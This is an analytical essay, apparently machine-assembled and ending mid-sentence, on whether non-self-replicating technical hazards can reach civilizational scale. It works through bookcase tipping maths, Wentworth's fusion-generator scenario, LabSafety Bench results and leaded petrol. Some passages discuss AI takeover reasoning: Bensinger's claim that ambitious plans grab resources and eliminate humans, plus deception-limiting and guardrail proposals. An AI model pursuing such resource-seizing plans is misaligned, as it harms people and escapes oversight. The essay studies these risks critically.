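# Whether unintended technical hazards can reach catastrophic scale without self-replication

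## What counts as a technical hazard, self-replication and catastrophic scale

An unintended technical hazard is a danger in a product, material, device or program that its designers and users neither wanted nor knew to be serious. For example, builders put asbestos into houses and ships long before doctors understood what the fibres did to lungs.

Much of the worry about global catastrophe concerns things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, or actors that pursue goals, such as hostile states. Most artifacts, such as insulation panels, do neither. The question is whether such artifacts can do harm on the scale of a whole civilization and, if so, whether that happens only when people adopt them in enormous numbers. The answer matters for design tools, meaning systems (AI or not) that produce designs on request but do not act in the world themselves. If a flawed design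 can spread only when people choose to build it, they have many chances to stop building it.

### Hazards without malice or goals

The words "neither wanted nor knew" in the definition rule out misuse. Someone who releases a poison to kill intends harm, and the remedy is to stop them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats knowledge and intention as a single spectrum, since nobody can intend a harm without being aware that it might happen. The spectrum runs from ignorance, through knowledge without intent, to intent. Unintended technical hazards belong near the ignorance end.

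The boundary between foreseen and unforeseen harm is not sharp. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still count a harm as unforeseen when the people creating the risk have some suspicions, or when only outsiders know about the danger. A product therefore stays in the category even if one chemist was worried about it. If makers and users in general learn of the danger and carry on anyway, the problem becomes one of incentives and coordination, although units already in use continue to do damage that nobody foresaw when they were installed.

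The definition also excludes goal-directed action. A human group or machine intelligence that is trying to reach everybody can anticipate people's plans for survival and work around them. A toxic coating or a faulty valve can't do this, so once people seal it off, it stays contained unless the seal fails. This is one good reason to expect accidents with artifacts to be easier to contain than attacks, though how much damage they do before anyone tries to contain them is a separate question.

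### Four ways for a harm to grow

A self-replicating thing makes working copies of itself without a human having to decide on each copy. Bacteria and computer worms do this. Writers on catastrophe often fail to distinguish self-replication from chain reactions, the dispersal of a fixed quantity, and copying by people.

Nearly everything in a shop spreads through copying by people. Each new car, tin of paint or installed app is where it is because someone decided to make, buy or install it, and "adoption" means these decisions taken together. Designs and ideas spread in a similar way. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "cultural replicators" for ideas, such as ideologies and viral videos, that encourage people to share them. The label fits loosely. Everyone who downloads a blueprint decides to do so and could have declined, so blueprints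 are better classed with copying by people.

A chain reaction is a physical process whose products set off more of the same process. In nuclear fission, a splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. The number of fissions grows exponentially, as a colony of bacteria would, but the bomb does not build other bombs. It is destroyed almost at once, and the reaction cannot spread beyond its fuel. One could stretch "replication" to cover this, but the narrow sense is more useful here because the question is whether a device that makes no further devices can still do enormous damage.

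Dispersal spreads a fixed quantity of a substance without making more of it, so the concentration falls as the area grows. One tonne spread evenly over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres is about two billionths of a gram per square metre. Dispersal can therefore do global harm only if people release a great deal of the substance, if traces of it are dangerous, or if it damages a system everyone depends on, as ozone-depleting chemicals did.

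### How much harm is catastrophic

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined civilizational devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction. He was concerned with harms so grave that even people who dislike surveillance or prize national sovereignty might accept drastic measures to avoid them.

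The first half of the threshold, 15% of the world's population, is about 1.245 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8,300,678,395. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month, which would make the figure 1.23 billion, a difference too small to matter here.

This threshold is very high. According to Bostrom, 15% of humanity is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish Flu and the Second World War as a share of population. He also notes that world output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* sets a lower threshold, defining a global catastrophic risk as one that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of the population, or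 some 830 million people today. A hazard that could kill 900 million people would meet the 10% threshold but not the 15% one, though few arguments about unintended hazards are precise enough for the difference to matter.

Timing is a harder problem, because Bostrom's wording refers to an "event" and many unintended hazards cause harm slowly. Spread over fifty years, 1.245 billion deaths would be roughly 25 million a year, with no single day recognizable as a disaster. It seems right to count such a case, since "at least as bad as" does not require the deaths to happen at once. No unintended hazard in a product has reached the threshold, quickly or slowly. Past cases can therefore provide evidence about how far harms spread, what carried them and what stopped them, but not an example of harm on this scale.

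### What replication adds

Suppose one machine can build a copy of itself in a day, and each copy starts building at once. There are 2 machines after one day, 4 after two days and 2ⁿ after *n* days. There are 1,024 after 10 days, about a million after 20, about 1.07 billion after 30 and about 8.6 billion after 33, which is more than one machine for every living person.

A factory that makes 1,000 units a day produces 30,000 in the same thirty days. It would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to make a billion. To match the replicator within the month, it would have to make nearly 36 million units a day, and people would have to supply the materials, the workers and the buyers.

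This comparison is correct but can mislead, because sales can double too. If the number of units in use starts at one and doubles every year, it passes a billion after the same thirty doublings, which take thirty years. Replication removes the human decision from each doubling and, in the usual examples, most of the time in which people could notice that something is wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that an early response to an exponential process may be much more effective than a late one. Stopping the daily doubling on day ten rather than day thirty, for example, leaves about a thousand machines to deal with instead of about a billion.

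Replicators also have limits, such as a delay before they can reproduce. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, use the term "birth-mature" for a replicator that can begin building as soon as it exists, and contrast it with Fibonacci's rabbits, which must wait one period before they breed. With a one-day wait, the population in the example above would follow the Fibonacci numbers and still pass a billion, after about six weeks instead of thirty days.

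The supply of materials is a more serious limit. Freitas and Merkle quote a calculation by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of molecular machines. He imagined a device of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also builds copies, the number of devices doubles 36 times in those ten hours, to about 69 billion. But the devices depend on a chemical bath for their ingredients, and growth must stop when those run out.

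Some real designs fall between self-replication and ordinary manufacture. In a scheme by the company Zyvex, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, a tiny robotic arm on one surface assembles a second arm on a facing surface, the two make two more, and the number keeps doubling until, for example, both surfaces are full. No engineer decides whether to build each arm, but the arms can multiply only as far as their supply of parts allows, and people must make those parts beforehand by lithography and place them exactly where the arms will pick them up.

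In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) centred his warning about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology on self-replication. He argued that a bomb goes off only once, while a single self-copying robot can become many and soon escape control. He is right about the number of units, but he leaves out how far the effects of one unit can extend, and the case of a product that already exists in a billion copies because people wanted it.

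### Spread without copying

Avin and colleagues separate how a catastrophe spreads from what is spreading. In their scheme, a global catastrophe has three components: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. In an asteroid strike, the critical system is food production, the mechanism is dust that travels around the globe and blocks the sun, and the failure is the lack of any means to deflect the asteroid. A regional crop failure also damages a critical system, but it falls far short of a global catastrophe because no mechanism spreads it to the rest of the world.

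Avin and colleagues distinguish three ways a threat can spread, which are natural dispersal, human-built networks and replicators. They say that dust and toxins can spread through air and water without replicating, but that a self-replicating threat in the same medium, such as a virus that infects several species of fish and rides the ocean currents, would spread much faster. They also say that a cyber attack can cascade through connected systems at the speed of digital communication, and that a worm could increase its speed and reach. In both cases, replication speeds up spread along a route that non-replicating threats can also use.

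Their scheme shows where to look but proves little by itself. It includes eight hypothetical scenarios, and most of those without a replicator are poor models for a faulty product. Asteroids and super-eruptions are not artifacts, and nuclear war is usually deliberate. The nearest match is what they call geoengineering termination shock, the abrupt warming that could follow if people cooled the planet artificially and then suddenly stopped. Dust from an asteroid impact can darken the whole sky because there is so much of it. It is a separate question whether people would ever release a manufactured substance in comparable amounts, or one so potent that the amount hardly matters.

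Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by how they grow, measured from the moment when people could first react. A risk is "large" if the damage is already immense at that moment. An asteroid strike is their standard example. A risk has "leverage" if the damage is still small but a few further steps multiply it massively, as when a few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. They think leverage is more common in technological and social systems built to concentrate power or control. A risk is "cascading" if it grows through many moderate steps, and an epidemic is the typical case. Cascades normally continue without anyone deciding to push them further, though escalating conflicts are a major exception.

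Self-replication fits most naturally under cascading risks, but a chain of failures can also cascade without copying anything, if each failure triggers the next. More surprisingly, a widely adopted product can count as a large risk, along with the asteroid. Suppose a billion people had installed something before anyone could tell that it was dangerous. The way Cotton-Barratt and colleagues measure time, it would be a large risk even if it had taken forty years to reach all those homes, because nobody could have seen the danger and responded during those years.

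Their other classification sorts risks by origin, based on how many people it takes to produce a risk and what those people know and want. They put the rough boundary between "few" and "many" at a hundred thousand to a million people, and add that many plausible risks need either far fewer people or far more.

| | Few people involved | Many people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm unforeseen | Unseen risk (an unprecedented technology with an unknown danger) | Latent risk (asbestos; fossil fuels in their first decades of mass use) |
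| Harm foreseen but not wanted | Accident risk (a nuclear war that starts from a fault in a system) | Commons risk (failure to act together against global warming) |
| Harm intended | Malicious risk (extreme terrorism) | Conflict risk (war, genocide) |

Unintended technical hazards make up the top row. Some accident risks also belong with them, namely those in which engineers knew that a failure was possible but badly misjudged how serious it would be. Bostrom's "Type-0 vulnerability", a technology whose hidden risk makes accidental devastation the default outcome of its discovery, is an extreme version of an unseen risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reason that the damage from a latent risk probably has to be indirect or delayed for so many people to stay ignorant of it for long enough. They add that latent risks have come true before, though none that threatened extinction.

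### Why most harmful things stay small

These categories rest on an argument about why so few bad things become global. People tend to recognise and scale up processes that help them, unless coordination problems prevent it. They tend to avoid processes that hurt them, and to discourage others from engaging in them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a process which harms significant numbers of people must "require minimal assistance from people, or otherwise bypass this avoidance mechanism".

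This avoidance belongs to what they call the prevention layer. Two more layers of defence stand behind it. Once people recognise that something is causing great harm, they may cooperate to stop it, so a global catastrophe must either impede that response or have so much momentum that nothing can be done. The last layer is resilience: people live scattered over the planet, some with years of stored food, and a few survivors might rebuild. The chance that a given risk ends in extinction is then

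*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*

where *c* is the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that a catastrophe becomes global despite the response, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Bostrom's threshold lies well below extinction, so for present purposes *e* drops out and the product *c* · *g* is what counts. If a hazard has a one in five chance of getting past prevention and a one in twenty chance of outrunning the response, the combined chance is 1%. Halving either probability halves it.

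A self-replicating hazard needs minimal assistance, since people do not have to do anything for it after the first release. A toxin in the wind and an explosion also meet this condition, without replicating. A harmful product can take the other route, which is to get around avoidance. People gladly supply all the assistance it needs, because the product is useful now and the injury comes twenty years later. Their avoidance mechanism is intact, but until then it has no injury to respond to.

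I would not rely too heavily on the argument, and neither do its proposers, who present their framework as a fairly abstract foundation for later work.

It covers what a harmful process must do to grow, but not how often this happens. The claim that people avoid what hurts them holds only to the extent that they can trace an injury to its cause.

### Two theses

The adoption thesis holds that an artifact that neither copies itself nor pursues goals can reach catastrophic scale only if very large numbers of people adopt it. Its reach then depends on many human choices, and people can halt its growth by choosing differently once they see the harm. The independence thesis holds that some artifacts of this kind could cross Bostrom's threshold even if few people adopted them, because the atmosphere, a shared network or the physics of a single event would give them the reach that an ordinary product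 gets from its buyers.

The adoption thesis is trivially true if it means only that somebody made the artifact and somebody had a use for it. A more substantive version is that the harm grows roughly in step with the number of people who adopt the artifact, and stops growing soon after they give it up. A substance from a handful of factories that injures people on other continents who never bought it would count against the first claim, and a material that goes on killing more people each year after everyone has abandoned it would count against the second. Establishing the independence thesis takes more than examples of injured bystanders, which are easy to find. It requires a mechanism that could credibly carry the harm from a few adopters to more than a billion people, or halve the world's output for a decade.

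## How a design tool can produce a danger nobody asked for

An unintended hazard can spread only after someone has created it without noticing. Engineers created such hazards for centuries without software. A design tool makes this easier in one respect, because the person who knows what the product is for no longer works out the details, and the tool works them out from the request alone.

### From a request to a hidden hazard

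A user writes a specification that names a few properties, such as capacity, weight or price. The tool searches possible designs for one that scores well on them. A property that the user did not name can take whatever value improves the score, or any value at all if it doesn't affect the score. The user then naturally tests the design for the properties in the specification, and it passes without anyone having checked the others.

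Suppose someone asks for a bookcase with six metres of shelving that takes up as little floor space as possible, in a room 2.4 metres high. They don't mention tipping over. The shelves are 30 centimetres apart and, for simplicity, every version weighs 24 kilograms when empty.

| Shelves | Height | Depth | Floor area | Sideways pull at the top that tips the empty case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, each 1.5 m wide | 1.2 m | 30 cm | 0.45 m² | 3.0 kg |
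| 5, each 1.2 m wide | 1.5 m | 20 cm | 0.24 m² | 1.6 kg |
| 8, each 0.75 m wide | 2.4 m | 15 cm | 0.11 m² | 0.75 kg |

The tool returns the tallest bookcase. The bookcase's owner measures the shelves and the floor, fills it with paperbacks and is pleased with it. With 96 kilograms of books on the shelves, a pull of 3.75 kilograms at the top tips it over, and a climbing child can easily pull that hard.

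This was not bad luck. A case of height *h* has *h*/0.3 shelves, so it must be 1.8/*h* metres wide, and with depth *d* its floor area is *A* = 1.8*d*/*h*. It starts to tip when the pull times the height exceeds the weight *W* times half the depth. The tipping pull is therefore

*F* = *Wd*/2*h* = *WA*/3.6

Halving the floor area halves the pull. Under these assumptions, any design that better meets the user's request does worse on the requirement they forgot to include.

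Other unnamed properties do not affect the goal. The choice of varnish, for example, does not change the floor area, so if one varnish in ten gives off an irritating vapour, the user has a one in ten chance of getting it, however long the search runs.

A simple model of the cases in between assumes that usefulness and hidden hazard both follow bell curves across the possible designs, with correlation *ρ*. If the tool examines *N* designs and returns the most useful, the expected hazard of that design is *ρ* · *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the average, where *m*(*N*) is the expected score of the best of *N* random draws, about 2.5 for a hundred designs and 4.9 for a million. With a correlation of 0.5, going from a hundred designs to a million raises the expected hazard from about 1.25 to 2.4 standard deviations above the average. With no correlation the expected hazard stays at the average,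 and with a negative correlation a harder search gives safer designs, as when a request for low fuel costs also reduces the exhaust. The power of a search therefore matters less than whether danger and usefulness are correlated in what the user wants.

One more line in the specification would have fixed the bookcase: a requirement that it withstand a pull of 3 kilograms, which rules out every version under 0.45 square metres. A carpenter wouldn't need that line, because carpenters know that children may pull on a bookcase. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, expect this kind of failure in automated engineering, which may miss requirements that seem too obvious to state or are hard to put into words. They also worry about tools that consider too little of a product's surroundings. They are mainly concerned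 with systems more autonomous than those in use today, and they think the risk is low if the AI only alerts engineers to possible errors.

Software already offers some evidence. Göpfert and colleagues report that most developers now use AI tools and name productivity as the main benefit. Several studies suggest, however, that the resulting code is less secure and that developers are too confident about its security. Security is a typical example of a property that users don't specify. A program can do everything its user asked and still let an intruder in, and tests of the requested functions won't reveal the flaw.

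Better tools may help less than hoped, because people check less when they find fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in one design out of ten and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 1% of designs go out with one. If the tool then improves tenfold but the reviewers relax and catch only 20%, 0.8% of designs still go out with an error. These figures are invented, but Göpfert and colleagues expect oversight to decline as errors become rarer, on top of the general tendency to accept what a computer produces.

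### The fusion generator

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same mechanism to much higher stakes in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). He imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical successor to the language models of the time, to design a fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. If he had, GPT-N would have correctly answered that it could. Once the plans are in wide use, somebody is bound to find this out.

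Nothing in the story malfunctions and nobody lies. Wentworth uses it to criticize the idea that AI is safe if people restrict it to actions they can undo. People cannot undo the publication of a design, and an AI that may not share information is of little use. He also argues that people are poor guardians because they do not fully understand what they want and cannot trace every consequence of a large change.

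Wentworth compares the tool to a table saw, which is safe if the operator uses it safely. This normally works because it's obvious how a saw could hurt someone. A powerful AI would be most valuable for problems too complicated for people, where the dangers are least obvious. Some table saws stop when the blade touches skin, so their designers have dealt with the hazard once and users don't have to deal with it every time. If safety is instead left to a thousand users, and each has a 1% chance of overlooking the crucial question, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%, unless people learn from early mistakes fast enough to bring the 1% down. Wentworth and his fellow researcher Rohin Shah disputed whether they would.

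Several readers objected in the comments under Wentworth's post. One called it a story about dangerous technology becoming available to everybody, in other words a problem of misuse, for which the remedies are to keep powerful models closed and control what released models can do. This is half right, because the deaths would come from people who set out to kill, but the danger itself is an unintended hazard.

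The story doesn't need a bomber, though. Another commenter mentions generators that leak radiation, or blow up when the builder's materials are not pure enough. Such a generator is an entirely unintended hazard, but it has a much shorter reach than the weapon in the original story, whose reach comes from somebody's decision to aim it. The generator endangers a household and its neighbours, and it can harm millions only if a great many people build one.

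Another objection is that builders need more than a design. They must also obtain the materials, shape them accurately and get the device to run, and the authorities can intervene at each step. Wentworth stipulates that the generator is cheap and simple, so this objection amounts to doubting that physics allows such a device. That doubt is reasonable for fusion. It does not apply to products made from ordinary parts, but their hazards are usually milder.

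Inventors can also learn to ask better questions. They could take courses in anticipating consequences, do structured interviews, or give their plans to a red team, a group that looks for ways a design could go wrong. These measures would probably have been enough in Wentworth's case, since any sensible checklist for a new energy source would include weapons. They help less with new kinds of hazard, because people write checklists from past experience. The need for better questions applies to human invention as much as to AI. A physicist who spent twenty years on the generator might publish the same plans with the same omission. But failed prototypes and talks with colleagues would have given her twenty years of chances to notice the danger, and a design tool could cut that time to an afternoon.

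One comment describes how training could make the omission more likely. Suppose 99 out of 100 people capable of inventing the generator would see the danger and keep quiet, while the hundredth would miss it and write an article. A model trained to predict published text would then learn from the hundredth person's article. This argument applies better to the GPT-N of 2020 than to models with further training on solving problems. Still, people tend to withhold the designs that worry them most, so their reasons for worry may also be missing from published text.

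Another reader proposed that a system should hand over a design only when it is confident the user understands its consequences. Under that rule, GPT-N in the story would have discussed the consequences for society before producing any plans. This takes the burden off the user, but works only if the system can foresee the consequences itself.

### AI without people in its data, or without goals

Some researchers hoped to make powerful AI safe by limiting what it knows about or what it tries to do. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) describes one such proposal, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which look inside a model, to check that it considers nothing else. Without a detailed understanding of human behaviour, the model would be much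 less able to deceive people. Hubinger thought such a model might still bring huge benefits, since protein folding and nanotechnology are purely technical problems.

He himself warned that a model that stays within its subjects could still build models that do not. He also warned that the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer, because a system that knows nothing about people cannot help align AI with them. He compared this to Bostrom's vulnerable world, in which the technology itself exposes civilization to destruction.

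The proposal might even make accidents with designs more likely. A STEM AI could know from chemistry that a vapour is toxic, and from mechanics that a tall bookcase tips easily, but it would have no reason to connect the tipping with danger to a toddler. A tool needs some idea of how people live to fill in what a user forgot to say, and the proposal removes that knowledge.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose an AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data and estimates how probable each one is, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system keeps no memory between questions, and developers train it to explain events rather than cause them. People could use it to speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems,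 and find out whether superintelligent AI can be made safe.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how their proposed AI would help to design experiments. A generator proposes experiments, favouring those likely to settle which theory is right, and people carry them out. The generator's score measures how much an experiment would teach but not how safe it is, so a dangerous experiment can score highly. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say that the generator needs a guardrail "to avoid sampling dangerous or unethical experiments".

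The guardrail is a second use of the Scientist AI. It estimates the probability that a proposal would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and rejects the proposal if that estimate exceeds a threshold. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimate. With a threshold of 1%, for example, an estimate of 0.5% would normally pass, but a cautious guardrail should reject the proposal if the plausible range runs up to 3%. Another suggested safeguard is to have a separate copy of the system judge whether showing an answer to people could cause harm.

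This is a real answer to Wentworth, because the guardrail checks for danger every time, whether or not the user thinks of it, like the saw that stops by itself. But it can find only dangers that follow from a theory in its world model. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to a nearly blind traveller with an altimeter who wants to find every mountain in the world and can never be sure that none is left. They propose including all existing scientific theories, so that at least no known one is missing. That would catch the dangers of the generator and the bookcase, but it might well have missed the danger of asbestos when builders first used it.

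### Would a random plan be lethal?

Rob Bensinger makes a much stronger claim in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, such as whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) that runs much faster than the original. He argues that if someone pressed a button to carry out the plan, it would very probably kill all humans.

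He gives three reasons. First, succeeding at something so hard usually takes enough knowledge and capability to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats. Third, people are both a resource and a potential threat, because their bodies, food, water and air can be used, and they might build a rival system. On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't require malicious intent.

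The bookcase shows that such an argument can be valid, because every version that fits on 0.12 square metres tips over at a pull of 0.8 kilograms or less, whether a careful carpenter or a random-number generator designed it. In terms of the bell-curve model, Bensinger thinks that success and harm are strongly correlated for very ambitious goals. His reasons make it plausible that grabbing resources helps, but they do not establish that the successful plans that kill everyone outnumber those in which a well-funded laboratory works on the problem for forty years. No one can count these plans, and giving shorter plans more weight does not settle the question. Each extra step of conquest would make a plan less likely, but a very short plan might be to build a powerful optimizer and leave the rest to it, which would bring the danger back.

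The danger also depends on how a design gets carried out. A design normally reaches the world through people who read it, pay for it and build it. They would refuse an open grab for resources, such as a step that used up the world's farmland, but they are bad at stopping a toxic coating, because it looks harmless on paper. If an automated laboratory carried out plans as fast as an AI wrote them, nobody would have the chance to refuse. But the AI would then be acting in the world, and would no longer be just a design tool.

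Real design tools tend to differ from random sampling. Most return an object, such as a shape, a molecule or a circuit, rather than a sequence of actions. A program that varies the height and depth of a bookcase can only return bookcases. General language models can write plans about anything, but they learn mostly from human work, and their designs for familiar tasks tend to stay close to it.

Bensinger expects this to change. He says that current methods are on track to produce things closer to random plans than to the plans of a civilization of people like the mathematician John von Neumann, though he grants in a footnote that neither picture is a particularly good approximation. He argues that a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model does not have to be a cloud. People trust plans, he says, because the plans they know are weak or came from human minds,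 and neither will be true of plans from advanced AI.

Some of this carries over to design tools. A search that scores designs only on shelf length and floor area may propose a free-standing bookcase 2.4 metres tall and 15 centimetres deep, which a human designer would reject because it could easily tip over. The further a request goes beyond what people have built, the less human practice there is to constrain the parts nobody specified. That is a good reason to expect more hidden hazards from ambitious requests, but it falls well short of showing that most of the resulting designs would be lethal, let alone lethal to everyone. Bensinger's May 2023 restatement of his case, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, relies on systems that understand their situation and want things, so it does not cover passive design tools.

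### How well AI recognises physical hazards

Wentworth assumed that GPT-N would have given the right answer if anyone had asked. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption with questions about laboratory safety, where a forgotten hazard can burn or poison somebody the same day. The main study, *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. One set of open questions about the scenarios required a model to list the hazards, and another required it to predict the consequences of a particular unsafe act. Another AI model graded these answers against lists of points that human experts had checked.

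The multiple-choice results were fairly good. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, got 86.55% of the text questions right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had the best score on predicting consequences, at 85.85%. Listing hazards was harder, and no model reached 70%. The models covered an average of 70% of the expected points about the most common hazards, but only 56% about the most likely accidents and 53% about mistakes in carrying out the procedure.

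In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, and GPT-4o had to name the risks that remain even when everything goes as it should. It listed fire under several headings but left out burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour. Zhou and colleagues often found that answers focused on one dramatic danger and passed over the others. Even a user who remembers to ask about hazards may therefore get a list that looks thorough but is incomplete.

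GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, scored highest in listing hazards, with 67.85%, largely because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues held every model to the same number of items, GPT-4o overtook it. A missing item may be minor or already known to everyone involved, so a score of 67.85% doesn't mean that a third of experiments would end in an accident. GPT-4o helped to draft the questions, which could have favoured it, although most models did about equally well on questions from university safety courses. The main limitation is that the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and are several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026.

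Some of the weaknesses may be easy to fix. Extra training on the benchmark's own material brought a small model, Llama-3-8B, almost level with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at listing hazards. But giving models relevant safety documents often made their answers worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the general material distracted the models from the details of the case.

Later studies support this. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 32 models, three of them built to control robots, on laboratory scenes shown from several camera angles. On average, the models performed 32.0% worse on more open safety tasks than on multiple-choice questions, so in March 2026 they were still better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. In June, Linghao Feng and colleagues released SciRisk-Bench, which covers ten kinds of risk in seven scientific disciplines. According to gentic.news, models failed most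 often in the "safety omission" category, and laboratory safety was also among their weakest. *Safe-SDL* (2026) concludes that laboratories run by AI need safety mechanisms outside the model, but it relies on Zhou and colleagues' results and adds no independent test.

People act on such advice. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions.

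Even so, a faulty procedure mostly hurts people close to it. Zhou and colleagues cite official figures of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024, including releases outside laboratories. That is about 13 deaths a year. If bad AI advice multiplied that number by a hundred, reaching Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity would still take more than 900,000 years. The comparison is crude because it covers one country and one kind of accident, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

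The same error has to reach many more people to do more damage. An AI can give the same flawed answer to a million users, or a single flawed design can go into mass production. If ten million households put up the tall bookcase, and one in ten thousand of those bookcases falls on somebody each year, the design injures a thousand people a year.

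## Harm that grows because people adopt the product

The tall bookcase's yearly toll is the number in use times the chance that each one injures somebody. Adding time gives an identity that holds for a hazard in any product:

harm = units in use × harm per unit per year × years in use

The first two factors are averages over the whole period, and the victims need not be the owners.

### What each factor would have to be

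Suppose a product stays in use for fifty years. To kill 1.245 billion people, the number that meets Bostrom's threshold today, it would need one of these combinations:

| Average number of units in use | Deaths needed per unit per year |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.5 |
| 100 million | one for every 4 units |
| 1 billion | one for every 40 units |
| 8.3 billion (one per person) | one for every 333 units |

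These rates are very high. If a billion households owned the bookcase and every fall killed somebody, 100,000 people would die each year, and reaching the threshold would take more than 12,000 years. The alternative threshold, a drop of more than half in world output for over a decade, is just as hard to reach. A product that made its users 10% less productive would cut output by only 10% even if everyone on Earth used it.

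The factors also limit each other. A product that kills one person a year for every forty units in use won't stay in a billion homes for fifty years, because people will notice and throw it out. A long delay between first use and death removes this limit. Suppose five billion people take up a product over twenty years, and it kills a quarter of them, but never sooner than twenty years after first use. By the time the first users die, everyone else has already had a harmful dose, and 1.25 billion people will die even if everyone stops using the product that day.

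Tobacco comes closest to this pattern. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2008 that smoking had killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and could kill a billion in the twenty-first if trends continued. Even over two centuries, the combined deaths would fall just short of the threshold, and smokers have known about the danger for much of that time.

### A century of leaded petrol

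Leaded petrol harmed people everywhere, including people who never bought any. In the early 1920s, companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of millions of vehicles spread the lead around the world, and that total emissions passed nine million tonnes of lead.

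Lead was already a well-known poison. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, lead in alcoholic drinks caused "Devonshire colic" in western Europe. In October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference the following May, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned about the danger to the public. A committee then examined drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The manufacturer, which had suspended sales, resumed them in 1926.

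The makers of leaded petrol knew that large doses of lead could kill, but few people believed that the traces in exhaust would do serious harm. Leaded petrol is therefore a borderline case of an unintended hazard for its first few decades. It no longer qualifies after the 1970s, when research on low doses in children helped persuade the US government to act.

By then nearly everyone was exposed to lead. In an American survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8% of young children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which the WHO now advises intervention. Chen and colleagues conclude that at least half of the world's population in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would call for intervention today.

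Health concerns were only one reason countries stopped using leaded petrol. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust, so cars fitted with them needed unleaded fuel. Production and use of leaded petrol then shifted towards poorer countries. Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021, about a century after the first sales.

### How many people lead kills

Estimates of how many cardiovascular deaths lead caused in 2019 differ by a factor of six, mainly because researchers disagree about how much lead damages the heart. The Global Burden of Disease study, led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, estimated about 850,000. It counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. A World Bank-funded study by Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana added other effects, such as hardening of the arteries, and estimated 5.455 million, according to WYSO's *A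 new study says the global toll of lead exposure is even worse* (2023).

Michael Brauer, who led IHME's work on lead, questioned this figure. Roy Harrison, an expert on air pollution at Birmingham University, objected that the link between blood lead and heart disease came from an American survey, and called applying it to the whole world "a huge jump of faith". TRT World's *Lead poisoning causes over five million deaths a year* reported that he also said the model used estimates of blood lead, not tests, for many developing countries.

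*Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?*, a blog post for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports a search for studies that could separate the effect of lead from that of poverty, since poor families are more likely to live near lead and also die younger for other reasons. Such studies use differences in exposure that arise by chance. The search found eleven on children's test scores but only two on adult deaths. One of those two used American racetracks where cars still burned leaded fuel. An estimated rise of 0.1 micrograms per decilitre in average blood lead came with 37 more deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people, from a base of 1,845. Scaled up to 5 micrograms, roughly the average in poorer countries, that makes 1,850 extra deaths per 100,000, which would double the death rate. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana had assumed an increase of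 about 50%.

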